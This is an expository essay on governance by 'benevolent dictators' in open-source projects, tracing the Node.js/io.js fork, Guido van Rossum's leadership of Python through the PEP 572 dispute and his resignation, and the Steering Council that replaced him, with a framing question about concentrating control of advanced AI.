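# Benevolent dictators in open-source software, and what their record says about entrusting advanced AI to one person or a small group

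## What a benevolent dictator is, and why contributors obey one

In open-source software, a benevolent dictator is a project leader, usually the founder, who has the final say on every decision and no fixed term. The full title, "benevolent dictator for life" (BDFL), began as a joke, but the arrangement is common. Linus Torvalds leads Linux this way, and Linux runs on most web servers and every Android phone. If one trusted person can run software that much of the world depends on, could the world trust one person, or a few, to direct advanced AI? To answer that, we first need to understand why programmers, who are mostly free to leave, accept such a leader's decisions.

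### How an open-source project works

An open-source project consists of a piece of software and the people who write it and publish its source code, the text that programmers edit. The licence gives anyone legal permission to use, change and redistribute the code. The code sits in a repository, an online store that keeps every past version. Most contributors cannot change the official repository themselves. They edit a copy and propose their changes to a maintainer, who is responsible for all or part of the project and decides whether to merge them. Programmers call the technical permission to change the official code "commit access".

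A fork is a copy of the code that other people develop separately, under other leaders. GitHub, the largest hosting site, also uses the word for the temporary copies that contributors make in ordinary work, so researchers call a lasting split a "hard fork".

### The joke and the job

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, moved to the United States in April 1995 to work at a non-profit research organization in Virginia. Three days later he met a handful of people who wanted a semi-formal group to oversee the language. They created titles that each began with "First Interim", including those of chairman, note-keeper and treasurer. Van Rossum became First Interim Benevolent Dictator for Life. Van Rossum (2008) reprinted the meeting's notes in *Origin of BDFL* and remarked that his was the only joking title. He guessed that Ken Manheimer or Barry Warsaw had invented it.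 The notes also contain a rough procedure for submitting and discussing changes to Python, so the group hardly expected him to make decisions without discussion. Van Rossum gave up the role in 2018.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the first well-known attempt to explain such leaders in *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998). He began by observing that open-source licences let anybody do almost anything with the code, yet programmers behaved as if projects had owners. He compared their customs to John Locke's theory of land, in which people come to own unclaimed ground by working it. Ownership of this kind carries duties. In the section *Project Structures and Ownership*, Raymond wrote that the dictator must credit contributors fairly and consult senior developers on key decisions. Someone who takes responsibility for a part of the project generally gets to control that part, and a wise leader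 seldom overrules them. Raymond likened the bargain to sharecropping, because the leader keeps the right to decide and gives contributors a share of the reputation in return for their work.

Karl Fogel makes the leader sound more like a judge than an owner. In *Benevolent Dictators*, a section of his widely used handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, he prefers the term "community-approved arbitrator". His typical dictator takes part in discussion as an ordinary developer, often defers to whoever knows the area best, and rules only when the group can't agree and most of its members want somebody to decide. Fogel thinks this reluctance is one reason successful dictators keep the role. Raymond and Fogel were both describing customs they knew from experience, and neither counted how many leaders follow them.

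### Where the power comes from

Founding a project gives a leader the first claim to authority. Fogel observes that because the founder was there before anyone else, accepting the founder's rule is often the easiest course. *Decentralization and Governance in IoT* (Sedrati, Stoyanova and colleagues, 2020) includes in its definition of the model that the founder need not have been chosen by anyone. It adds that nearly all projects start this way because few people are there at first to make decisions.

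A leader's judgement does more than seniority to hold a project together for decades. Judgement is unusually easy to assess in open source, because much of the argument happens in public archives where a newcomer can look up what the leader decided and how it turned out. Fogel does not think the leader has to be the best programmer, but the leader does need enough skill to understand any proposed change and the ability to recognise good design in other people's work. The leader also needs restraint, because sounding too certain early in a discussion makes dissent feel pointless.

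People presumably also defer more readily to a leader whose mistakes they can undo. Fogel notes in *Consensus-based Democracy* that the repository keeps old versions, so developers can reverse most decisions, at least until other code comes to depend on them.

Founding a project and showing good judgement give a leader power only if contributors respect the leader for them. They create legitimacy, which means that contributors accept the leader's right to decide even when they dislike the decision. Control over commit access, the trademark, the servers or the money gives a leader power even over contributors who have lost that respect.

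A leader who controls commit access can refuse any change to the official code and can shut out any maintainer. The trademark's owner decides who may use the project's name. Fogel writes in *Forks* that when two groups claim to be the real project, whoever owns the trademark or controls the web domain usually settles the matter by fiat. Servers hold the website, bug reports and downloads, so the people who run them largely determine which version reaches users. As for money, Fogel warns that when one company employs most of the developers, they are unlikely to join a fork the company opposes, whatever they privately want.

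Fogel nevertheless calls control of the official repository "irrelevant", arguing that prolonged abuse would drive developers to another copy. That seems right for the code itself, but it is much less clear for names and servers, as the later disputes over WordPress and RubyGems showed.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied people can leave, as customers do when they stop buying (exit), or stay and tell the people in charge what is wrong (voice). Members who feel they have some influence over an organisation grow attached to it, and this loyalty leads them to complain before leaving. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) applied these ideas to online communities and distinguished affective voice, which persuades, as a speech in a debate does, from effective voice, which is binding, as a vote is.

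Under a benevolent dictator, contributors have a great deal of affective voice and almost no effective voice. They can argue for months and may persuade the leader, but no majority can oblige the leader to do anything. Restraint on the leader must therefore come mostly from contributors' ability to exit.

Fogel thinks the threat of a fork restrains leaders very well. In his chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure*, he asks the reader to imagine a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory at any time and move to the copy. Such a ruler would govern carefully. He concludes that free software has no true dictators, because a leader who decides badly faces a revolt and a fork, and normally compromises long before that. On this view, the threat matters more than the fork itself, since a fork hurts nearly everyone and both sides know it.

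Some support for this comes from outside software. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) examined servers for the game Minecraft, where by default a single administrator has complete control and players can easily move to another server. Administrators' power grew with the size of the community. The paper connects this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that tyrants who must compete for subjects may end up governing as if they were benevolent. The correlation could mean that players put up with a strong administrator because they can leave, or just that large servers need more administration. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) suggests only that informal norms and the ease of leaving "might constrain" Reddit moderators, who are not obliged to accept members' demands.

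Hirschman described how exit can fail. A "lazy monopolist" is comfortable because a few of the most demanding customers can leave while the rest stay. A project leader could end up in the same position if the sharpest critics leave one at a time instead of forking the project, and complaints then die down.

### A fork from start to finish

Node.js, which lets programmers run the web language JavaScript on servers, went through the whole cycle in 2014 and 2015. Its creator, Ryan Dahl, had sold the copyright and trademark to a company, Joyent, in 2010, and was no longer involved. By 2014 many contributors were unhappy that one company owned the project and that the project leader had to approve every improvement.

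Isaac Schlueter, a participant, recounted the first half of the story in *Io.js* (2014). In July 2014 the organiser Mikeal Rogers opened a private discussion about moving Node.js to a neutral foundation. The talks went public in August, and the group formed a technical committee that included six of the project's top eight contributors. The group kept a working copy of the code, which it still hoped to merge back. On 9 October Joyent's chief executive, Scott Hammond, told Rogers by phone that the copy violated the company's trademark, and the group made it private as a sign of good faith. In November Hammond repeated that Joyent would defend the name by every legal means and asked the group to pick another. On 26 November Fedor Indutny, one of the most active contributors, published the fork as io.js, and the committee moved there.

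The io.js fork took all of the Node.js code with it. The Register's *Node.js fork io.js hits version 1.0* (2015) reported that more than 110,000 existing Node.js add-on modules worked with version 1.0 when it came out in January 2015. Much of the development work moved to io.js as well. According to InfoQ's *Node.js and io.js Merge Under the Node Foundation* (2015), contributions to Node.js had fallen throughout 2014, while contributions to io.js in January 2015 exceeded all of the older project's peaks.

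Joyent kept the Node.js name, and users were slower than programmers to move to io.js. Some developers asked whether io.js would last, and others feared that two versions would mean twice the work. But Hammond was losing the people who wrote the software. In February Joyent announced a foundation with a technical steering committee, backed by IBM, Microsoft and PayPal, and invited the io.js developers back. Hammond later conceded that a small core had run Node.js on a "BDFL model" which newcomers found hard to enter. In May the io.js committee voted to join the foundation.

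The settlement reflected what each side held, so the reunited project took its code and governance rules from io.js and its name from Joyent. The Node.js Foundation (2015) released the combined version that September, under a steering committee of 15. People were downloading the software more than two million times a month. Joyent still owned the trademark and licensed it to the foundation. The company later transferred it to the foundation's successor, as Sepi reported in *Node.js Trademarks Transferred to OpenJS Foundation*.

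NodeSource, in *Was This Trip Really Necessary?*, judged that the fork had cost little beyond some short-term certainty, though as a company with staff in both camps it had reason to sound pleased. The case is certainly an unusually happy one. Most of the leading contributors left together, large companies were ready to support them, and the owner of the name wanted peace. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, cite an earlier count of how 220 forks ended:

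| Outcome | Share of forks |
|---|---|
| Both projects carried on | 43.6% |
| The fork died | 29.8% |
| The original died | 13.8% |
| Both died | 8.7% |
| The two merged again | 3.2% |

These were forks that Wikipedia mentioned in 2011, so obscure failures are mostly missing. Fogel's statement that most forks do not succeed may well be true of all forks. Forking has lost some of its old stigma. Zhou and colleagues found 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, and the 18 developers they interviewed generally viewed forks positively, often as complements to the original projects.

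### Power by default

In Fogel's argument, contributors choose to obey, because they could leave and they stay. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, doubts that they made a choice. In *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), he argues that the software behind online communities gives founders and administrators nearly absolute power from the first day, and that users have stopped noticing. He traces this acceptance to early online bulletin boards, which often ran on a computer in somebody's house. Users were like guests there, and an annoyed host could shut the board down. Computer permission systems, which let an administrator control everyone else's access, fitted this arrangement. Schneider sees the same tolerance in business, where investors let Mark Zuckerberg control Facebook through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones.

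Schneider's *How's That Open Source Governance Working for You?* applies this to Linux and WordPress. The tools that such projects use don't include elections, juries or term limits, so a community that wants them has to build them. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common technical standard to make that easier. Debian, a version of Linux with a written constitution, and Python after van Rossum both built their own governance systems, but Schneider regards them as outliers. He also argues that leaving a group is harder than it sounds when the people one needs to work with are all inside it.

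Schneider's argument is historical, and it does not show that contributors would prefer elections if offered them. He accepts that many young projects, including his own, should be dictatorships, but he maintained his main argument in a chapter of his book *Governable Spaces* (2024). If he is even partly right, a long reign is poor evidence of earned trust, because the leader may have lasted only because the founder's account came with all the permissions and contributors' consent was never needed.

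Node.js offers some support for both sides. Its contributors changed how the project was governed by leaving, much as Fogel would predict. But this worked because they left as a group, and they still had to bargain with the owner of the name.

Three questions therefore apply to each leader, in Python, in Linux and in the projects that followed other paths. The first is how the leader earned trust, and whether contributors could see the judgement they were relying on or merely inherited the arrangement. The second is whether disputes ended by persuasion, by decree, by somebody's departure, or by the use of a trademark or a server that no fork could copy. The third is how power passed on. Raymond recorded a custom that owners who can no longer maintain a project should publicly hand it to someone else. Fogel noticed that projects tend to drift towards group rule and rarely return, since restoring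 a dictator means that everyone else in the group gives up influence. Neither observation helps much when a leader dies or disappears without warning. Programmers measure that risk by the "bus factor", the number of people whose sudden loss would stall the project, which is one when a single person holds all the passwords.

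## Python: how Guido van Rossum led, and why he resigned

Guido van Rossum created Python in 1989 and had the last word on the language until July 2018. He had that power at the start because he wrote the first version, not because anyone gave it to him. Other programmers accepted the arrangement for so long partly because they trusted his taste. When he resigned, Brett Cannon, a core developer (someone with commit access to Python), credited him with a consistency of design that voting by committee would have lost. Cannon added that van Rossum had shown everyone how to behave. *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) reprinted the tribute.

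### How a proposal was decided

Anyone who wanted a major change to Python had to write a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP. The author was expected to answer objections and build agreement as well as describe the idea. About half of PEP authors were not core developers. An author would usually try the idea out on python-ideas, a mailing list for speculative suggestions, and revise the draft in response to criticism. PEP editors oversaw the quality of the document. Discussion then moved to python-dev, the main list for core developers. When the author thought the draft was ready, they asked van Rossum for a "pronouncement", and he accepted or rejected the proposal.

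Van Rossum could also let someone else decide on a particular PEP. This "BDFL-Delegate" was normally a senior developer who knew the subject better than he did. Nearly half of the delegated proposals concerned packaging, the system for distributing and installing Python code, and the core developer Nick Coghlan decided most of those.

### Who influenced the decisions

Most of this took place on public mailing lists, so outsiders can check how dictatorial it was. *Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development* (Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger, 2021) draws on 1,553,564 emails from six Python lists, sent between March 1995 and the day van Rossum resigned. Of these, 91,311 concerned 466 PEPs. The researchers attribute the decisions on 415 of those PEPs to van Rossum and the other 51 to delegates.

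Van Rossum joined the discussion of 406 of the 415 PEPs he decided. He sent 7,757 messages about them, more than any other individual, although PEP authors together sent 19,173. To gauge how central each person was, Sharma and colleagues also mapped who wrote to whom and measured how often each person lay on the shortest path between two others. On the PEPs that van Rossum decided, only the authors as a group were more central than he was, and Coghlan came close behind him. On the delegated PEPs, the delegates were far more central than van Rossum.

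However, delegating a decision did not save van Rossum much writing. He took part in 48 of the 51 delegated discussions and sent 791 messages, about 16 per PEP, compared with 19 per PEP when he made the decision himself.

To find out how the decisions came about, one of the researchers spent three months reading the messages about the 248 PEPs that ended in acceptance or rejection. For 193 of them somebody had stated how the decision was reached. Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger (2021), in *Extracting Rationale for Open Source Software Development Decisions*, give the five commonest grounds:

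| Ground for the decision | What it meant | PEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Contributors agreed | 57 |
| Lazy consensus | Nobody objected | 43 |
| Inept PEP | The proposal had a clear defect, such as a marginal benefit | 42 |
| Decree | Van Rossum decided regardless of the community's views | 17 |
| Tie-break | Contributors were split, so van Rossum chose | 15 |

When contributors had reached a collective view, van Rossum or his delegate accepted it 99% of the time. The researchers list one case in which he overruled a majority, when he rejected PEP 326 with the remark "Python is not a democracy."

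These numbers probably understate how active he was. The 42 "inept" proposals include 18 that van Rossum himself rejected, mostly because he disliked the syntax. Together with the decrees, the tie-breaks and PEP 326, these suggest that his own judgement settled roughly a quarter of the 193 decisions. The labels are also debatable. Sharma and colleagues count PEP 285, on Python's values for true and false, as a tie-break, yet they also quote van Rossum saying that he accepted it "despite the negative feedback". In 2003 he rejected PEP 308, a shorthand for choosing between two values, because it lacked an overwhelming majority, but in 2005 he changed his mind and added such a shorthand by decree.

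Van Rossum's agreement with the community is weak evidence that he followed it, because he was the most active person in the discussions and helped form the opinion he later ratified. The archives also can't show how many people dropped an idea because they knew he wouldn't like it.

Even with those corrections, this is close to Karl Fogel's picture of the dictator as an arbitrator who mostly waits for others to agree, and far from rule by whim. But delegates always sided with the community's view and generally handled proposals that were headed for acceptance anyway, which left the disputes to van Rossum.

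### PEP 572 and the walrus operator

The quarrel that ended his rule concerned a small piece of notation. In Python an equals sign attaches a name to a value, but only as an instruction in its own right. It can't do so inside a larger expression, such as the condition that controls a loop. Angelico, Peters and van Rossum (2018), in *PEP 572*, proposed a second operator, `:=`, which names a value and also passes it on to the surrounding expression. Programmers nicknamed it the walrus operator. A loop that reads a file line by line shows the difference:

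```python
# Before
while True:
    line = fp.readline()
    if not line:
        break
    process(line)

# With the new operator
while line := fp.readline():
    process(line)
```

Both loops do the same thing and stop when the file runs out.

The case for the operator was that programmers would use it often and gain a little each time. Van Rossum searched code at Dropbox, where he worked, and found that programmers had written code that ran the same search twice to save a line. Tim Peters, a veteran core developer, checked his own old programs for places where the operator would have made the code clearer. He found larger gains only occasionally, but so many small ones that the total surprised him, he wrote in a message quoted in *Examples for PEP 572* (Smith, 2018).

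Several opponents agreed that the operator had its uses but thought they did not justify the added complexity. In the *PEP 572* thread on python-dev, Shannon (2018) doubted that Python would be better off with two assignment operators that differed so subtly. Pitrou (2018) thought the feature would make the language more complex while adding almost no power. Cannon, quoted in Coghlan (2018), thought the benefit was too small to justify giving every reader of Python one more thing to keep in mind.

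Langa (2018), in *(name := expression) doesn't fit the narrative of PEP 20*, argued that `:=` did not fit the "Zen of Python", the maxims set out in PEP 20. One maxim favours a single obvious way to do each thing, and `:=` would add another way to assign. Langa also expected that the style guide would have to discourage its use in odd places.

The two sides also disagreed about beginners. Pitrou asked whether the operator would make Python easier to learn. Peters (2018) answered in the *PEP 572* thread that almost no new feature makes a language easier for a complete beginner, because each one adds to what they must learn.

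More evidence would hardly have settled this, because everyone could read the examples and people still disagreed about which version looked better. Victor Stinner, who opposed the PEP, admitted that his own taste was an unreliable guide. In a message that Furman (2018) quoted in another *PEP 572* thread, he wrote that he had strongly opposed two earlier additions to Python and now used both happily. A contributor with that experience has a good reason to defer to a leader, at least on syntax.

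### From draft to acceptance

Chris Angelico, the proposal's first author, drafted it on 28 February 2018. It went through four rounds of argument on python-ideas before Angelico (2018) brought it to python-dev on 17 April, where many core developers opposed it. Pitrou blamed the two-list system. People willing to follow long threads on python-ideas may be more tolerant of adventurous changes, so a draft can do well there before many core developers have looked at it. Peters (2018), in *PEP 572 at the Language Summit next week*, thought the proposal had moved to python-dev too early, because even its supporters had not agreed on a version. When Stinner remarked that many people seemed to be repeating one another, Peters replied that this had happened "hundreds of times".

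Angelico, quoted in *Guido van Rossum resigns as Python leader* (D'Aprano, 2018), thought this draft got so far because of van Rossum. The day after the resignation, Angelico wrote that the same idea had been quietly dropped on python-ideas more than once, and would have been dropped again without van Rossum's explicit support early on. He thought the controversy arose because "the rest of the world disagreed with Guido". If Angelico was right, van Rossum departed from his usual role. On most PEPs he waited to see where opinion settled, but here he supported an idea that would otherwise have been rejected.

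His support also changed how others argued. On 26 April Langa dropped out of the discussion, saying he expected the PEP to pass because van Rossum and Peters both favoured it.

Stinner could no longer keep track of who thought what, so on 2 May he asked the core developers whether they liked the current draft. In his invitation, *Poll* (2018), he joked that this could not be a vote, since van Rossum was the only person allowed to vote. In *Results of the poll* (2018), published a week later, Stinner reported that three people liked the draft, 29 disliked it and six had no opinion. Edge counted two polls during the debate, and neither favoured the proposal.

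The result was lopsided, but the vote was on the draft of early May. Berker Peksağ voted against it but said he would have voted in favour if the change had been fully compatible with existing code. Stinner's count left out two more people who supported a variant that van Rossum and Peters had suggested. Coghlan, however, thought the objections were serious enough to send the whole concept back to python-ideas.

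Van Rossum knew the process was in trouble. In *PEP 572 at the Language Summit next week* (van Rossum, 2018), he told the core developers that he would try to give them a balanced summary at their May meeting, and that he also wanted to start looking for "a better way to make decisions".

On 22 May van Rossum and Peters joined Angelico as authors, and the three revised the draft heavily. Van Rossum was now judging a proposal he had helped write. He could have named a delegate to decide it, as he had for 51 others, but he kept the decision for himself. The three also failed to post the new version to the mailing list, so for several weeks many people were presumably attacking an outdated draft.

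The announcement also caused confusion. On 2 July, van Rossum (2018) wrote in the thread *Informal educator feedback on PEP 572* that he would accept the PEP as it stood. The next day Stinner pointed out that articles were already reporting the PEP as accepted, although its official status was still "Draft", and asked which was right. Van Rossum replied that he had said "I will", not "I might", and that he was unlikely to change his mind.

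People kept objecting. When one of them wanted a different spelling, van Rossum (2018) replied in *PEP 572, VF/B, and "Shark Jumping"* that the race was over "and your horse has lost". He said he had seriously considered using the word "as", but liked `:=` better each time he compared examples. On 6 July, van Rossum (2018) told the core developers in *Please be patient* that the amount of feedback had overwhelmed him.

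By then some opponents also wanted the argument to stop. In a message quoted by Gonzalez (2018) in *A "day of silence" on PEP 572?*, Pitrou wrote that, much as he disliked the PEP, further threads about it were useless. His response shows legitimacy in practice, since he treated the decision as final even though he thought it was wrong.

On 9 July, van Rossum (2018) posted a near-final draft of PEP 572, apologised for not having shared the May revision, and asked people to stop trying to change his mind. He formally accepted the PEP within the next three days, and the operator it proposed became part of Python 3.8.

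### The resignation message

On 12 July, van Rossum (2018) told the core developers in *Transfer of power* that he was removing himself entirely from decision-making. He began by saying that, after PEP 572, he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and "find that so many people despise my decisions".

The effort is well documented. Edge, who covered the debate for the news site LWN, called it quite probably the worst in Python's history and wrote that van Rossum had been burning out for several years. There is less evidence of the contempt. D'Aprano guessed that people had abused van Rossum in private and on social media after he announced the decision, but said he was extrapolating from the message.

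Van Rossum also gave reasons unrelated to the walrus operator. He said Python would have to manage without him eventually, because he was getting older, he had medical problems that he chose not to list, and there was always "that bus lurking around the corner". He would stay on as an ordinary core developer and might have more time to mentor people.

Then he wrote, "I am not going to appoint a successor." He asked the core developers whether they would create a democracy, an anarchy, a dictatorship or a federation, without saying which he preferred. Eric Raymond had recorded a custom that a departing owner hands the project to somebody. Van Rossum gave no reason for breaking with it, but there may have been no obvious heir. Christian Heimes, one of the first to reply, had been thinking about the succession for some time and could not see one clear candidate. A successor would have received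 van Rossum's power without the decades of decisions that had led people to accept it.

Van Rossum wasn't worried about everyday work. People seldom asked his opinion on bug reports or small code changes, and when they did, the matter was usually minor. He thought the most important questions were how to decide PEPs and how to admit new core developers. He suggested writing the answers down as PEPs, which might together form "a kind of constitution".

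Van Rossum still settled a good deal about how he would be replaced. He addressed his resignation message to "the current committers" and told them to work it out for themselves, which left the choice of a new government to the core developers rather than Python's millions of users. He reminded them that the code of conduct still applied, and that anyone who disliked it might have no option but to leave. A few days later he rejoined the thread to say that the choice did not belong to the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the language, of which he was also president. He told the developers "You all are doing fine", Edge reported, and wanted to stay out of the debate himself.

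### Was one person's stamina the weak point?

Van Rossum's resignation could show that Python depended too heavily on one man's endurance. It could also show that the system was sound, because its leader could leave without the project collapsing.

The point about endurance is a strong one, and the way Python made decisions added to the strain. Under a voting rule, people who lose a vote have to persuade many others to reopen the question. In Python they had to persuade only van Rossum, so it made sense to keep writing to him. Neil Schemenauer, whose comments Edge reported, said that a careless message takes a moment to write, but hundreds of people then have to read it. Van Rossum could hardly ignore the messages, since people accepted his rulings partly because he had heard them out. Stinner told him after the resignation that making a decision had been the only way to stop the flood of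 emails.

Delegation could have relieved van Rossum, and in packaging it did. Coghlan ran that area for about five years and handed it to Paul Moore the month van Rossum resigned, apparently without dispute. But the delegates' other work was mostly on uncontroversial proposals, so van Rossum kept the decisions that wore him out, partly by choice. He sponsored, co-wrote and ruled on PEP 572, and much of the anger that might otherwise have gone to a committee or a delegate went to him.

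Evidence also supports the claim that he could leave without harm. The first replies included several workable plans. Heimes suggested a ruling group of three or five. Stinner wanted core developers to vote on each PEP, and Antoine Pitrou proposed studying how other large projects governed themselves. Cannon preferred either a new dictator or a group of three. The developers who replied had argued over PEPs for years, and many had decided some themselves. Stinner even said he had started to like the new syntax. An elected five-person council took over in 2019.

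But his departure left Python for months with no agreed way to approve a major change. Langa asked how the core developers could adopt a constitution when nobody had the authority to accept one. Raymond Hettinger proposed a pause in major language changes to give everyone time to digest the recent ones. In *Petr Viktorin as BDFL-Delegate for PEP 580* (2018), a message from that October, three months after the resignation, the writer, apparently van Rossum, said he would still approve PEP 544 because he had promised its author. He called this a special case, not an example of how Python would accept PEPs in general while its governance was undecided.

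A loss of stamina therefore seems the better explanation of why he left. Python came through it well in large part because of how he left. He went voluntarily, remained available for questions, and told the core developers that the choice was theirs. If he had died suddenly while still in charge, they would have faced the same two questions with nobody to say who was entitled to answer them.

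## Python after Van Rossum: how a new government was chosen and how it has worked

When Guido van Rossum resigned in July 2018, Python's core developers had no procedure for choosing his replacement. Edge reported that Brett Cannon hoped people would write rival plans for a new government and van Rossum would pick one, but van Rossum stayed out of it. The developers therefore had to agree on a way to choose, which *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018) called a "meta-problem". They wanted to finish by the end of the year, in time to approve substantial changes for Python 3.8. They expected "a PR crisis" if the question was still open at the PyCon US conference in 2019.

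### What other projects did

Nathaniel Smith, a core developer, asked for volunteers to study how other projects governed themselves. In *Organizing an informational PEP on project governance options*, he wrote that choosing a system of governance deserved at least as much care as the developers had given to picking a code-hosting site. *PEP 8002* (Warsaw, Langa and colleagues, 2018) describes six open-source projects and how Microsoft makes decisions internally.

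Two of the six projects still had one dominant figure. Fernando Pérez, who founded the Jupyter notebook software, could overrule his steering council and name his own successor. Anders Hejlsberg led the design of Microsoft's language TypeScript. His leadership kept the language consistent but left outsiders little to do beyond making suggestions. Rust and Django had carried on without their founders in charge, run by teams and boards.

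Leaders in these projects seldom used their powers of last resort. Django's technical board could veto new members and settle deadlocks, but it had never done either. Contributors to OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, generally preferred to reach agreement themselves rather than send disputes to its technical committee. But the survey covered only active projects, so it provided little evidence about which arrangements tend to fail.

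### Seven plans

By November the developers had seven proposals to choose from, ranging from an elected dictator to anarchy, as Cannon put it in *An update on Python's governance*.

In *PEP 8010*, Barry Warsaw (2018) proposed keeping a single leader, to be called the Gracious Umpire Influencing Decisions Officer, or GUIDO. He argued that one person can hold to a vision of a language over many releases, while a committee tends to collect features that suit whoever is on it. He asked whether Python should become three times faster or preserve its C API, the interface that connects Python to code written in C. Neither answer is wrong, so a committee might never agree and might leave things unchanged by default. The leader would serve for about four and a half years, and three elected advisers could call a recall vote if they were unanimous. A leader who wrote a proposal would have to let an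 impartial delegate rule on it, a rule that addressed a weakness van Rossum's last decision had exposed.

In *PEP 8012*, Łukasz Langa (2018) opposed having either a leader or a council. He wrote that nobody else had van Rossum's combination of skills. A leader who had won a close election might split the project with the first controversial ruling, and would be an obvious target for lobbying. He also complained that proposals for an unnamed dictator let readers picture somebody they admired. He told them to picture the worst person on the team, and added, "Imagine it's me." He thought a council would have the same faults and also quarrel internally.

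Langa's plan gave decisions to teams of experts in each part of Python, but a proposal would fail if more than a third of the active core developers voted against it. Langa suspected that PEP 572 would not have passed under that rule (Edge, 2018, *Picking a governance model for Python*). He was very likely right, given how lopsided Victor Stinner's poll had been.

Smith and Donald Stufft entered late, with a plan whose first stated goal was to "be boring". They reasoned in *PEP 8016* that programmers are not experts in government and that Python was a poor place to experiment (Smith and Stufft, 2018). They copied substantial parts of the text from Django's rules. An elected council of five would have broad powers but use them as little as possible, mainly to set up procedures through which others could decide. The council could also adopt parts of the rival plans later.

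### The quarrel over how to vote

At a meeting in September, a working group had drafted rules for an instant-runoff vote with public ballots. Voters rank the options, and the count eliminates the least popular option and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices until one option has a majority. Langa declared the rules active on 22 October. In his notice, quoted in *Vote on governance will happen between Nov 16* (Stufft, 2018), he said he wanted to give everybody enough warning, and that van Rossum and Carol Willing had asked for the matter to be settled well before PyCon.

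Other developers objected that a few people who happened to be in the same room had settled the matter. They could not read the arguments because the volunteer note-taker had no interest in four hours of discussion about voting systems, as one participant explained in *Python Governance Electoral System*. Smith, quoted in *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018), wrote that letting some core developers resolve disagreements "by pure fiat" would set "a really unhealthy precedent". The article also describes the critics' technical objection, which cited the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where an instant runoff eliminated a candidate who would have beaten each rival head to head.

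Some people wanted to stop debating the voting system and hold the vote. A contributor to the thread *PEP 8001* argued that every voting system is bad in its own way, and that the only question worth asking was whether this one would make the result illegitimate.

Langa gave way after a poll in which 86% approved of the Condorcet method, where the winner has to beat every other option head to head. Instant runoff was the least popular choice. He wrote in *Python Governance Electoral System* that the process mattered less than the feeling that it reflected the will of the core group. The poll was weak evidence of that will, because only 25 of the 65 core developers on the forum had taken part. One of the others complained in *If you care about the voting method, please vote* (2018) that he hadn't known the poll might change the rules. Cannon changed them anyway because the result was so lopsided.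 The developers also made the ballot secret after at least one said he would not vote in public.

### The vote of December 2018

Of the 94 core developers entitled to vote, 62 did so, a turnout of 66%, according to Durbin (2018), in *Python governance vote (December 2018)*. The forum post *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018) gives the full ranking, with the score of each plan against the winner:

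| Place | Plan | Who would decide on PEPs | Votes for and against, compared with PEP 8016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PEP 8016 | An elected council of five, or people it chose | Winner |
| 2 | PEP 8012 | Teams of experts, with no leader or council | 22–40 |
| 3 | PEP 8011 | Three core developers | 20–37 |
| 4 | PEP 8015 | An elected committee of five, delegating to teams | 18–41 |
| 5 | PEP 8014 | Elders who judged whether the community agreed | 9–50 |
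| 6 | PEP 8010 | One elected leader with three advisers | 15–44 |
| 7 | PEP 8013 | A council of people who were not core developers | 6–55 |

The idea of a new leader divided voters. On the anonymous ballots, ten put it first or joint first, and 15 put it eighth and last. Only 20 put the winning plan first or joint first, but 48 of the 62 voters ranked it in their top three positions. An instant-runoff count of the same ballots would also have elected that plan, so the change of method did not affect the result, though it probably helped the losers accept it.

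Voters could also rank "further discussion" above any plan they disliked. The winning plan beat that option by 57 to 4. Most of these developers even preferred the plan for another single leader to further discussion, by 43 to 18.

### The rules in PEP 13

The winning text became *PEP 13* (2018), Python's constitution. Only active members of the core team can vote, which excludes ordinary users of Python. The team consists of the core developers and others who do trusted work on the project. New members need two-thirds of the votes in a core team ballot, and the Steering Council can veto them. Members who have made no significant contribution for two years can lose both the vote and commit access.

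The core team elects a new council after each feature release, which now means once a year. Members can serve any number of terms. No more than two can work for the same employer, and if voters choose three from one company, the lowest-placed of them gives up the seat to the next candidate. In the first days after the resignation, Langa had warned that a company could control a group of three by employing two of its members.

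Any core team member can call for a vote of no confidence in one council member or in all five. If another member seconds the call within a week, the core team votes for two weeks, and a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough for removal. Four of the five council members can expel somebody from the core team, but not during a no-confidence vote, so the council can't win one by expelling its opponents. The council also can't rewrite the rules on its own, because amendments need two-thirds of the votes in a core team ballot.

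Van Rossum was the first to start organising the council election, and he won one of the five seats in early 2019. The council took office nearly seven months after his resignation. He withdrew after that short first term and has been an ordinary core team member since. In *Should we consider Ranked Choice voting for SC elections?*, van Rossum (2024) opened new discussions on changing the voting system. A year later he asked the council to fund a translation service, and it approved the money for one year.

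### Who votes and who wins

Turnout has been respectable. *PEP 8106* (Durbin, 2024) reports that 76 of 100 eligible members voted in the election for the 2025 council. Under the system then in use, each voter could approve up to five candidates, and more than 60% of voters approved each of the five winners.

In the election for the 2026 term, 74 of 106 members voted, or 70%, to fill five seats from six candidates. They used a new system called Bloc STAR, in which voters give each candidate up to five stars. To fill a seat, the count takes the two candidates with the most stars and elects whichever of them more voters scored higher. The loser goes back into the pool for the next seat. Durbin (2025), in *PEP 8107*, set out each step:

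| Seat | Winner (stars) | Other finalist (stars) | Voters preferring each | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pablo Galindo Salgado (313) | Savannah Ostrowski (249) | 36–19 | 19 |
| 2 | Savannah Ostrowski (249) | Barry Warsaw (239) | 34–29 | 11 |
| 3 | Barry Warsaw (239) | Donghee Na (191) | 38–25 | 11 |
| 4 | Donghee Na (191) | Thomas Wouters (187) | 36–33 | 5 |
| 5 | Thomas Wouters (187) | Gregory P. Smith (173) | 34–26 | 14 |

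The candidate with more stars won each runoff, so adding up the stars would have elected the same people. With six candidates for five seats, voters could only choose whom to leave out. They left out Smith, who had served for four years, and brought back Wouters, whom they had voted off a year earlier.

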